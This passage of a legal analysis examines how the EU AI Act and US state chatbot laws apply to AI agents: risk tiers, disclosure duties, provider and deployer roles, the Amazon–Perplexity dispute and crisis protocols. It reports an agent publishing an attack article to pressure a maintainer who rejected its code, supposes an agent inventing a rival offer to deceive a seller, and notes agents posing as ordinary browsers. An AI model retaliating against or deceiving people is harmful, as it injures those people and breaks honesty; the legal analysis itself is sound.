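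The employment category also covers the selection of self-employed people. One of the Commission's examples is an online platform that uses AI to rank people a consumer could hire for a task. The Commission counts this as high-risk because the ranking affects those people's future work and income, even if the customer's task is minor.

In a footnote, the Commission makes an exception for software that evaluates offers rather than the people making them. The exception would probably cover an agent that collects quotes from three plumbers and accepts the cheapest. If the company sells the agent as a way to find the most reliable plumber, and the agent ranks plumbers on their reviews, the Commission's example fits rather well. The footnote does not make clear how to treat agents that weigh price and reputation together, as many real agents would.

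Asking the user to approve each step does not change an agent's tier. According to the Commission, classification at this stage depends only on whether the system's purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot use that oversight to argue that its system is not high-risk.

Splitting the work between several agents does not avoid high-risk classification either. If one agent collects job applications, another scores them and a third writes the rejections, the Commission assesses all three as one system. It explicitly applies this approach to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

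A provider can still exempt a system from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, checks past human decisions for patterns, or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work. An agent that chooses between people will usually be profiling them, so it will usually not qualify.

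### When a user steers a general agent into a high-risk use

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which its provider intends it, as shown by the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider has to settle this before the system goes on the market. That is easy for a program that only calculates credit scores, but the user of a general agent is still choosing its tasks months after its release, and may choose different ones every day.

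A café owner might give a general assistant forty job applications and tell it to invite the best five people to an interview. The assistant reads and ranks the applications and sends the invitations. If a company had sold the assistant for this purpose, it would clearly be high-risk, but here the purpose came from the café owner's one-sentence instruction.

Whether the assistant's provider is responsible depends on how it has presented the product. In paragraph 12 of the draft, the European Commission proposes that a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them, and the provider has to describe any limits clearly in all its materials.

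DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment or legal research. The firm also writes that the user of a general tool defines its intended purpose. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers only to the provider's intention. The better view is that a user can change the purpose later, which the Act covers in a separate rule.

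Under Article 25(1), a deployer or other third party who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. If the assistant's provider had consistently excluded recruitment, the café owner might become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

It is debatable whether typing an instruction is enough to change a system's purpose. The café owner has not altered the software, and treating a single request as creating a new regulated product seems harsh. But Article 25(1) lists substantial modification separately from a change of purpose, which suggests that a system's purpose can change without any technical work. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

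The café owner could also get no help from the original company. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, that company stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. It doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Providers therefore have two reasons to write exclusions, and a small business that ignores them would have to show that the system is safe without being able to inspect it.

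There is a good argument for paragraph 12. Without a provision like it, a company could sell a general-purpose agent, say nothing about recruitment or credit, and leave its customers with the legal risk, even though the company knows much more about the agent and can more easily make it safe.

There are also good arguments against it. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a test that depends partly on which uses are foreseeable blurs that distinction. The Commission might reply that a use counts as misuse only if the provider has ruled it out. The draft also describes the high-risk category as limited, covering only systems that pose significant risks. That description would be inaccurate if the category included nearly every general assistant.

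Paragraph 12 is also weaker than it first appears, because it concerns what providers write and how they present their products but does not require an agent to refuse a high-risk task. A company could exclude recruitment from all its materials and still supply an agent that ranks job applicants when asked.

Agents are harder to classify than chatbots because they choose some of their own steps. A user might ask an agent to get the roof repaired, and the agent might find eight local roofers, rank them by their reviews and phone the one at the top. Neither the company nor the user set out to build a tool for selecting self-employed workers, so it is doubtful whether the agent has an intended high-risk purpose. The roofer at the bottom of the list still loses the job, as they would on a platform built for ranking roofers.

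Even if a general assistant counts as high-risk, its ordinary users may gain little. For a system that calculates credit scores among other things, the European Commission would check compliance only for the credit scoring, which is the high-risk use. If the Commission took the same approach to a general assistant, the developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements for sorting job applications but not for buying laptops.

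### Rules for the model inside the agent

Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, whatever tier the products built on them fall into. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put such models on the EU market have had to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the Commission, the autonomy and tool use that make a model a capable agent can be decisive for designation. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, including those from its use in agents. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how to do this.

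The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report in 2025 on how the Act applies to agents. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), which presents the report, describes an agent as a general-purpose model plus scaffolding, the program that gives the model tools. The Act regulates both parts, but through different chapters, and the companies that supply them share responsibility. The report also matches possible safeguards to individual articles of the Act.

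This division has some practical advantages. If a start-up builds an inbox manager on another company's model, the start-up is responsible for the product under Article 50, while the model's developer has to document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, test it for dangerous abilities. But the systemic-risk duties address harm on a very large scale, so they do little for a person whose agent has sent a confidential letter to the wrong address.

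A year later, Gardhouse and Oueslati, two colleagues of Staes-Polet, were more critical in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*. They point to harm that arises only when agents interact, even though no single model output is harmful. For example, a user's agent and a garage's agent might haggle politely over many messages and settle on a price that neither the user nor the garage would have accepted. The Code of Practice acknowledges such risks, but Gardhouse and Oueslati object that it gives no guidance on how to reduce them and does not settle whether model providers are responsible for them.

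Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and tools. The Commission's plan to assess linked agents as one system moves partly in this direction, but only for high-risk uses. The plan would not help with the garage, because car repairs are not in Annex III. It would also be hard to apply where the two agents belong to different companies and neither company controls the whole exchange.

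These criticisms concern what the duties require once an agent is covered, so they are consistent with the Commission's statement that its definitions are wide enough to cover agents. The critics have the stronger case on those duties, because they apply to a model or a system that a company puts on the market, while some of the harm comes from what an agent later encounters.

### Providers, deployers and people at home

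The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, even if it charges nothing. The European Commission gives the example of a company that offers an agent to consumers under its own brand. A firm that retrains an existing system and offers the result under its own name becomes the provider of that result.

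A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, meaning it decides what to use the system for and how, even without technical control. A relocation firm that has the correspondent phone landlords for its clients is a deployer. The firm's employees are not separate deployers, because they act on its instructions.

People who use an agent only for personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties. The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out such use, and Article 2(10) also exempts these people from deployers' obligations. The Commission reads the conditions strictly, so the activity must be both personal and non-professional. Anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from it is acting professionally. Someone who lets the inbox manager handle family mail is exempt, but a freelance translator who lets it answer clients is a deployer. A person who resells trainers every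 weekend and has the correspondent haggle over prices is probably a deployer too.

For now, this distinction rarely matters to users of the four example agents, because deployers' duties under Article 50 mostly concern deep fakes, certain published texts and systems that recognise emotions. It will matter more when the high-risk rules apply, because deployers will then have to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them.

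The exemption covers the user but not the provider. The Commission's example is a person who puts deep fakes on a family Christmas card. That person does not have to label them, but the provider of the software must still mark them in a form that machines can detect. Similarly, a user at home does not have to do anything when the correspondent phones a hotel, but the correspondent's provider must have designed it to disclose that it is an AI. This duty extends to everyone who deals with the agent, no matter who uses it, so it protects the receptionist, whom most US state chatbot laws leave out.

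Providers outside the EU have the same duties if they put their agents on the EU market or if people in the EU use the agents' output. The Commission would not apply the duties on the basis of incidental or unforeseeable use alone. For example, an American might ask an agent that is available only in the United States to phone a hotel in Lisbon. The company could hardly claim that the call was unforeseeable if it advertises the agent for booking trips abroad, but the claim would be much more convincing if the agent is for ordering pizza locally.

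The exemption for private users leaves a gap when they steer an agent into a high-risk use. A parent might ask a general assistant to rank ten babysitters by their messages and online profiles. If the provider has consistently excluded recruitment as a use, its system is not high-risk, and the parent has no deployer duties. The phrase "other third parties" in Article 25(1) is wide enough in theory to make the parent a provider, but it would be odd to expect a parent to carry out a conformity assessment. The babysitters would probably have none of the high-risk protections, although the AI Act would not protect them from a parent who chose by instinct either.

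### When the duties start and who enforces them

The high-risk duties for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. EU legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Applies from | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
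| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit and job selection |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

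Some agents may be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before that date. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 could then keep selling it unchanged. Few companies leave an agent unchanged for long, however, and replacing its language model with a much more capable one would probably be a significant change, while a routine repair probably would not.

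The amendment also determines who supervises agents. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility when the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a start-up's agent that runs on another company's model, and they keep responsibility for some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure.

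The AI Office will therefore supervise many of the best-known assistants. It can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and impose fines. If a company does not cooperate, the Office can also charge it periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### Where the four example agents fall

All four agents are in the transparency tier today. None has high-risk duties yet, because those duties do not apply to anyone before December 2027.

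| Agent | Tier in December 2026 | What could make it high-risk from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Transparency | Inferring the user's emotions from their voice or face |
| Shopper, as part of a general assistant | Transparency | Broad marketing that does not exclude high-risk uses |
| Correspondent | Transparency | A purpose that includes ranking self-employed people |
| Inbox manager | Transparency | A purpose that includes sorting job applicants by suitability |

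A companion chatbot, the type US state laws regulate most heavily, is in the same tier as the help window on a bank's website. The Act does not treat emotional attachment as a reason for a higher tier. Article 5 could still apply if the app exploited a user's age or poverty and caused significant harm, but that threshold is much higher than any in California's SB 243. A voice feature could change the app's tier, because Annex III includes emotion recognition. The Act limits that term to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so it would cover an app designed to detect distress in a user's voice but not one that only reads "I feel awful" in a message.

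Buying a laptop is not a use listed in Annex III. Whether the shopper is high-risk depends on the assistant's other functions, as it does under California's and Connecticut's definitions, and on whether the Commission keeps paragraph 12. A separate app marketed only for shopping would avoid this problem. If the shopper paid by instalments, the lender's credit check would be the high-risk part of the transaction.

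The correspondent's usual tasks, such as haggling with a garage over a repair or chasing a refund, are also outside Annex III because they don't involve selecting anyone. The correspondent comes closer to Annex III when a user asks it to find a good decorator, especially if its provider advertises that it can. The decorator's legal form could matter, since the Commission counts sole traders, but not companies, as natural persons.

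An inbox manager that only sorted mail might not have transparency duties, because the Commission does not consider that a spam filter interacts with people. This one also answers letters, so it has those duties. Its sorting can make it high-risk if someone uses it for hiring. Filing applications by the job they mention would probably be a narrow procedural task, which Article 6(3) exempts. Marking some applications as less useful would not be exempt, according to the Commission, because that is a judgement about their value. An inbox manager makes such a judgement whenever it moves a message out of sight as unimportant, and it may do this to a job application just as it does to a newsletter.

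## Telling people they are dealing with an AI

All twelve state companion chatbot laws require disclosure, and so does the AI Act's transparency tier, which covers all four example agents. Disclosure should be the easiest chatbot protection to extend to agents, because "I am an AI" fits into an email or a phone call as easily as into a chat window. The European Commission has extended it to agents, at least in its guidelines. Most US laws require disclosure only in particular circumstances, which rarely include an agent contacting a stranger.

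### The four conditions in Article 50(1)

If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires its provider to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies only if the system meets all four conditions that the European Commission lists in paragraph 30 of its guidelines.

The system must be an AI system as the Act defines it. The inbox manager qualifies because it writes its own replies. Ordinary out-of-office replies and stock answers that follow fixed rules do not qualify.

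The AI must be intended to interact, meaning that information or actions can go both ways and the exchange is conversational or responsive. A single question and answer is enough. The AI may also start the exchange, which matters for the correspondent because it usually writes or phones first.

The duty to disclose applies only when a person interacts directly with an AI. If a customer service employee uses AI to help write replies, the customer is interacting with the employee. But a company cannot escape the duty merely because a human could step in. A service that mixes human and AI messages has to disclose the AI ones unless a human, acting as the main contact, properly reviewed and sent them. An email therefore needs no disclosure if the user read the AI's draft, corrected it and sent it. A user who taps "approve all" on thirty drafts has hardly reviewed them, though the guidelines do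 not specify how much review is enough.

Finally, the other party must be a natural person. This excludes background exchanges between AI systems, including agents, if nobody is meant to see the output. The correspondent can settle an appointment with a garage's booking agent without labelling its messages, as long as they stay between the two agents. The shopper does not have to tell an online shop's checkout page that it is an AI either.

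The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators are already using them. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, repeats the four conditions in its advice to providers and also discusses agents.

### What paragraph 31 adds for agents

Paragraph 31 applies the four conditions to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else, while it carries out a task. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

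Providers often cannot know in advance whom their agents will interact with. When they cannot, the Commission wants them to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person, including someone who works for a company. Conventus Law, commenting on the May 2026 draft, described this as a shift from disclosure where interaction is certain to disclosure where it is plausible. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a commentary on the final version by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the Commission's approach a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1).

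The agent should also disclose itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when the user authorises something or receives a report. The Commission's key steps include those where the agent relies on another AI system's output. The shopping agent's user already knows that an AI is buying the laptop, so another notice saying so adds little. It would help more to learn that the agent had based its choice on reviews written by another AI, but paragraph 31 does not clearly require that, because it only requires the agent to disclose "itself".

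The case for requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI has stronger legal support than the case for requiring it to disclose the person behind it. The first duty comes directly from Article 50(1), which does not mention that person. The Commission justifies the second disclosure by the need for transparency about delegated authority and accountability, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agent discloses only that it is an AI could reasonably argue that it has complied with the Act.

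The guidelines do not specify whether the agent must name the person it acts for or whether "a private client" would be enough. A landlord who learns only that an AI has written to him does not know who wants the flat or whom to hold to an agreement. But someone leaving a violent partner may have good reason not to give their name to twenty landlords.

A breach of Article 50 can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone can complain to the authorities, so the receptionist does not need to be a customer of the company that made the agent.

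### Notices that are not enough

According to the Commission, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, although riskier situations call for repeated reminders. The duty applies separately to each new person, so if a receptionist hands the phone to a mechanic, the agent also has to tell the mechanic that it is an AI.

A sentence in the terms and conditions does not meet the duty on its own, and neither does a watermark that only software can detect. A general statement that a website uses AI is also not enough, because it does not tell people which messages come from the AI. Nor is it enough to say that a system "uses LLMs" (large language models) without explaining what this means for the reader. In a phone call, a distinctive tone can support a spoken statement but not replace it.

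The Commission also rejects vague terms such as "assistant". This matters more for agents than for chat apps, because many people have human assistants. If an AI agent signs an email to a landlord as "Maria's assistant", the landlord may well think a person wrote it. Labeling the email at the top as written by an AI agent for Maria would avoid the problem.

An agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. A receptionist who asks "Am I talking to a real person?" is entitled to a truthful answer, even if the agent already disclosed that it was an AI at the start of the call.

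Article 50(1) makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. The provider has to consider everyone who is likely to encounter the system, not only its target customers. If the general public can use the system, and the public includes children or others who are less likely to realise they are dealing with an AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

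The Commission's examples of obvious interactions include coding assistants that only professional developers can use and built-in AI that only helps run a home appliance. Helpdesk chatbots do not qualify. None of the four example agents would either, because all are consumer products. The correspondent is the furthest from qualifying, since its voice sounds human and the people who answer do not expect a machine.

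### Where disclosure belongs in a chain of actions

One objection in the press is that the EU texts do not specify where in an agent's chain of actions the disclosure belongs. This is a fair criticism of the Act itself. Article 50(5) requires disclosure no later than the first interaction, which is easy to identify in a chat but much harder in a task with two hundred steps. Paragraph 31 resolves much of the objection by tying disclosure to the people an agent interacts with.

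In the laptop purchase, the shopping agent tells its user that it is an AI when they start. It then reads reviews and compares shops without meeting anyone, so it has no one to tell. If it asks a question in a shop's chat window, it should say there that it is an AI, because a person may be typing the answers. The checkout page needs no notice, because the user is not asked to confirm this delegated purchase and so could not be informed there. The user's next key step is the report on what the agent bought. If the agent leaves a note asking the courier to ring twice, a person will read it, but the courier cannot reply to the agent, so this is probably not an interaction.

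The objection is stronger when a chain of agents involves several companies. For example, the correspondent might write to a garage's agent, which passes the message on to a mechanic. Paragraph 31 covers agents that reach people through other agents, so the correspondent's provider may have to tell the mechanic that an AI is involved. However, the garage's agent controls what the mechanic sees, and the guidelines do not explain which provider must make sure the notice reaches the mechanic.

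The disclosure can also disappear when a human joins the chain. If the user copies the agent's text into their own message, the recipient is dealing with the user, and Article 50(1) does not apply. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it means the same landlord can receive the same words with or without a label.

### What triggers disclosure in the United States

EU law requires disclosure by default, with narrow exceptions, while the US laws mostly require it only in specific circumstances, such as when there is an attempt to deceive or a consumer asks.

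California's 2019 bot law protects anyone a bot communicates with. The person using the bot breaks the law only if they hide that it is a bot and also intend to deceive someone about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

This test is hard to apply to agents because the statute concerns what a person intends. An agent might invent a rival offer to push a price down, deceiving the seller without its user's knowledge. The user might be liable if they told the agent to bluff, but it would be harder to hold anyone liable if the agent bluffed without being told to.

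Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for commerce. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must say so if the consumer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve health data and advice on important personal decisions. Maine's 2025 law applies whether or not the consumer asks. Anyone who uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade with a consumer must give clear notice if the way they use it may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are dealing with a human.

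Maine's wording easily covers an agent, but both laws assume that the business uses the AI and the consumer does not. A consumer's agent reverses these roles. When the correspondent phones a garage, it works for the consumer, and the person who needs the notice is the garage's receptionist, whom neither law was written to protect. The laws would protect a third party if a business were using the agent, for example if someone who sells used trainers for a living had the correspondent negotiate with private buyers.

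Under SB 243, if a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled into believing that it is human, the operator must give clear notice that it is not. This duty refers to a "person", while other duties in the act refer to a "user". When the companion app messages its user's sister, she is arguably a person interacting with a companion chatbot, and a friendly message with no label could easily mislead her. An operator would reply that the act as a whole concerns users and that legislators were not thinking about third parties. The reading that covers the sister fits the words better, but it would not help the people the correspondent contacts, because the correspondent is probably not a companion chatbot.

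New York's law requires operators of AI companions to give notice at the start of an interaction, whether or not anyone would be misled. They must give it only to "a user", so the sister gets none. Washington's ban on claiming to be human is a useful rule for agents because it prohibits a false claim rather than requiring a disclosure. But it too protects only users of companion chatbots, so it would not stop the correspondent from telling a receptionist that she was speaking to a human.

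The bans on posing as a professional usually work the same way, since they apply to chatbots that a state's law already covers. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is wider. It bars AI systems from using terms that imply a licensed health professional is providing care or advice, and its protection is not limited to users. If the inbox manager presented itself as a therapist when answering the friend's letter about a bad month, this law might protect the friend. It would not apply to a correspondent that pretended to be the user's lawyer.

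A federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts phone calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers therefore generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone or a home line. The message must also begin by identifying who is responsible for the call. Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute.

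Unlike most of the US laws, these federal rules protect the person who answers the call. They require the caller to disclose who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is an AI. In 2024, the FCC proposed a rule that would require AI disclosure. By contrast, the text of Article 50(1) requires disclosure of the AI, and only the guidelines add disclosure of the person behind it.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Does it protect a third party? |
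|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Any direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Yes |
| California, 2019 bot law | Intent to deceive someone online about a sale or vote | Yes, but rarely in practice |
| Utah | A clear question from a consumer, or high-risk advice in a licensed occupation | Only a consumer dealing with a business |
| Maine | Trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer | Only a consumer |
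| California, SB 243 | A companion chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person | Arguably |
| New York | The start of an interaction with an AI companion | No |
| Washington, from 2027 | Use of a companion chatbot, including any claim to be human | No |
| Federal call rules | An artificial voice | Yes, but they reveal the caller and not the AI |

### One email and one phone call

Suppose a user gives the correspondent two jobs. It emails a landlord to ask about a flat, offers $100 a month less than the advertised rent, and signs with the user's name. Then it phones a garage to ask for a lower price on a repair, and a receptionist answers.

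If the landlord lives in California, the email probably breaks no disclosure law. The landlord may believe that a human wrote it, but the agent has not deceived him about its content, because the offer is genuine and the user wants the flat. The bot law also defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and applications, so a private email may not qualify. SB 243 does not apply because it covers companion chatbots, and the agent has no relationship with anyone.

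The phone call is outside the bot law because it does not take place online. California also requires callers to disclose an artificial voice in certain automated calls that play a prerecorded message, but this does not cover the correspondent, which generates its speech during the call. Under the federal rules, calls to a garage's business landline generally do not require consent, though the correspondent should still identify the person responsible for the call. If it called the landlord's mobile instead, he would probably have consented by putting the number in his advertisement.

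New York adds no disclosure requirement here, because its companion law does not cover the correspondent. The federal call rules apply as they do in California. In both states, the receptionist may therefore hear a customer's name without learning that she is negotiating with software.

In the EU, the correspondent's email must visibly state that an AI agent wrote it, and the correspondent must begin the call by saying that it is an AI. Under the guidelines, it should also say whom it is acting for. Signing the email "Maria Lopes" may satisfy this, but it also makes the email look as though Maria wrote it. If the correspondent doesn't disclose that it is an AI, its provider is responsible, not Maria.

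The difference is large for the receptionist, but the provider would only need to add one sentence to the email and one to the call. A provider could use the European version everywhere, though some may hesitate because people might hang up on an AI or bargain harder with it.

### What agents disclose in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Three of the 30 supported watermarks on generated media, but the Commission would not accept a watermark as notice under Article 50(1).

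The index summarises this as most agents not disclosing by default that they are AI, which goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour, so the 21 would include an agent that always said it was an AI if its maker never mentioned this. They asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Thirteen of the thirty are business platforms, which generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them, so the figure is not a good estimate for consumer agents alone.

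The number is still discouraging. Article 50(1) requires providers to design disclosure into the system, and a company that had done this would have good reason to advertise it. But the data date from seven months before the duty applied, so a new count could be quite different.

An incident from February 2026 shows why the second disclosure, about who is behind the agent, can matter more than the first. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with around 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human is involved and can show that they understand the change. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh describing how he closed a code submission from an AI agent's account, MJ Rathbun, as a matter of routine. The agent then published an angry article attacking him.

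Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report on the German technology site heise, MJ Rathbun was openly the persona of an AI agent, and Shambaugh cited the agent's own website when he closed the request. He would have learned nothing new from a notice that it was an AI, but he did not know whose agent it was. In the post reprinted as the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he described it as an agent "of unknown ownership". The person running it came forward only later.

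Shambaugh believes the agent wrote and published the article autonomously to shame him into accepting its code. Mossdorf is more cautious and writes that it "apparently" did so. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a human prompted an attack like this, which is another reason to want a name.

If the guidelines had existed and EU law had applied, paragraph 31 would have required the agent to reveal on whose behalf it was acting. The Commission lists coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) can cover, and the article has no exemption for free and open-source systems. But the name would have been useful to Shambaugh only if it was accurate, and an agent has only the information its user has given it. The Commission suggests verifiable credentials, such as those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, but does not require them.

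### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself to a website

Websites also have an interest in knowing whether a visitor is an agent, but Article 50(1) does not protect it because a website is not a natural person. In the United States, the question has reached the courts in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

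A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting software. According to Staufer and colleagues, only 7 of their 30 agents publish stable strings and network addresses that a website could check. Six explicitly use strings like those of the Chrome browser, so their visits look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from.

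Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (31 October 2025) accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Chrome and demanded that Perplexity's agents identify themselves. Amazon sued in November. In a passage of the complaint quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, it argued that agents acting inside customers' password-protected accounts create risks for those customers, and that it needs to know which visitors are agents to manage those risks.

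Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant". A person who sends a friend to a shop does not have to tell the shop. Amazon instead compares AI assistants to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's refusal to take part. Neither comparison settles the matter, because identification would both help Amazon protect accounts and let it shut out a rival's shopping agent. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it.

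Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Both laws punish unauthorised access to computers. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated it on 4 August.

The central question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing the site. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI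 browser.

The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in this statute and to the way this assistant works, and it declined to set general rules for agents, so the ruling does not establish that agents may hide. The result might be different for an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts the shop from there. Many agents that work while the user's laptop is closed probably run this way, perhaps including the shopper. The court also left Amazon free to restrict access through its terms of service.

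The ruling survived a challenge in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but Amazon is still pursuing the lawsuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, since the August ruling depended on that.

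Over the same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

So far, no court has decided that a shopping agent must identify itself to a website, but a shop may try to require it by contract and can block agents that it detects. A contract claim carries a risk for users, because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's conditions. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users would stand legally if Perplexity escapes liability. He worries that people might unknowingly break such terms if every website could impose them. But he adds that Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and that it is not obvious why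 the law should ignore them.

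## Recognising a user in crisis when the agent is working, not talking

A crisis protocol is harder to extend to agents than an AI disclosure. A company can write a disclosure once and attach it to every email or call, but a crisis protocol has to respond to something a person says. All twelve state companion chatbot laws require operators to have a protocol, and several specify who must express distress, and to whom, before the operator must act. These details rarely matter in a chat, where the user can only be talking to the chatbot, but they matter a great deal when an agent reads its user's mail or phones strangers.

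### Who must say what, and to whom

New York requires AI companion operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but the New York State Senate's text limits this duty to what is "expressed by a user to the AI companion". When the companion detects such a statement, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988, the national suicide and crisis hotline. The law firm Davis Polk points out in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025) that the New York act defines self-harm broadly but never explains what counts as an "expression" of it or which efforts are reasonable.

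California requires a referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", without saying to whom. An earlier draft covered distress "expressed by a user to the chatbot", according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A court might infer that legislators dropped "to the chatbot" because they wanted the law to cover distress expressed to anyone. The change may also be a by-product of redrafting, since the enacted protocol is mainly about preventing harmful content and no longer about "addressing" what users say.

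Connecticut has the narrowest trigger. The Connecticut General Assembly's act requires the protocol to detect what a user expresses to the companion only if it is "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* has the widest detection duty. Operators need reasonable methods for identifying "expressions of severe harm or eating-disorder related self-harm", and the act does not specify who must express this or to whom. Few agents will be covered, though, because Georgia copies New York's definition of a companion, which is based on three behaviours.

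| State | What triggers the duty | Speaker | Addressee | Is a protocol a condition of offering the product? | After a first referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User | The companion | Yes | No further step |
| California | Expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User | Not stated | Yes | No further step |
| Connecticut, from January 2027 | Clear risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | User | The companion | Yes | Second referral, in line with clinical best practice |
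| Colorado, from January 2027 | A "user prompt" about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User | The service, by implication | No, it is a separate duty | Escalation |
| Georgia, from July 2027 | Expressions of severe harm | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Escalation |

The Colorado entries follow the April 2026 wording of the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the signed act confirms that the protocol responds to user prompts, and the state's draft rules confirm that the act mentions escalation.

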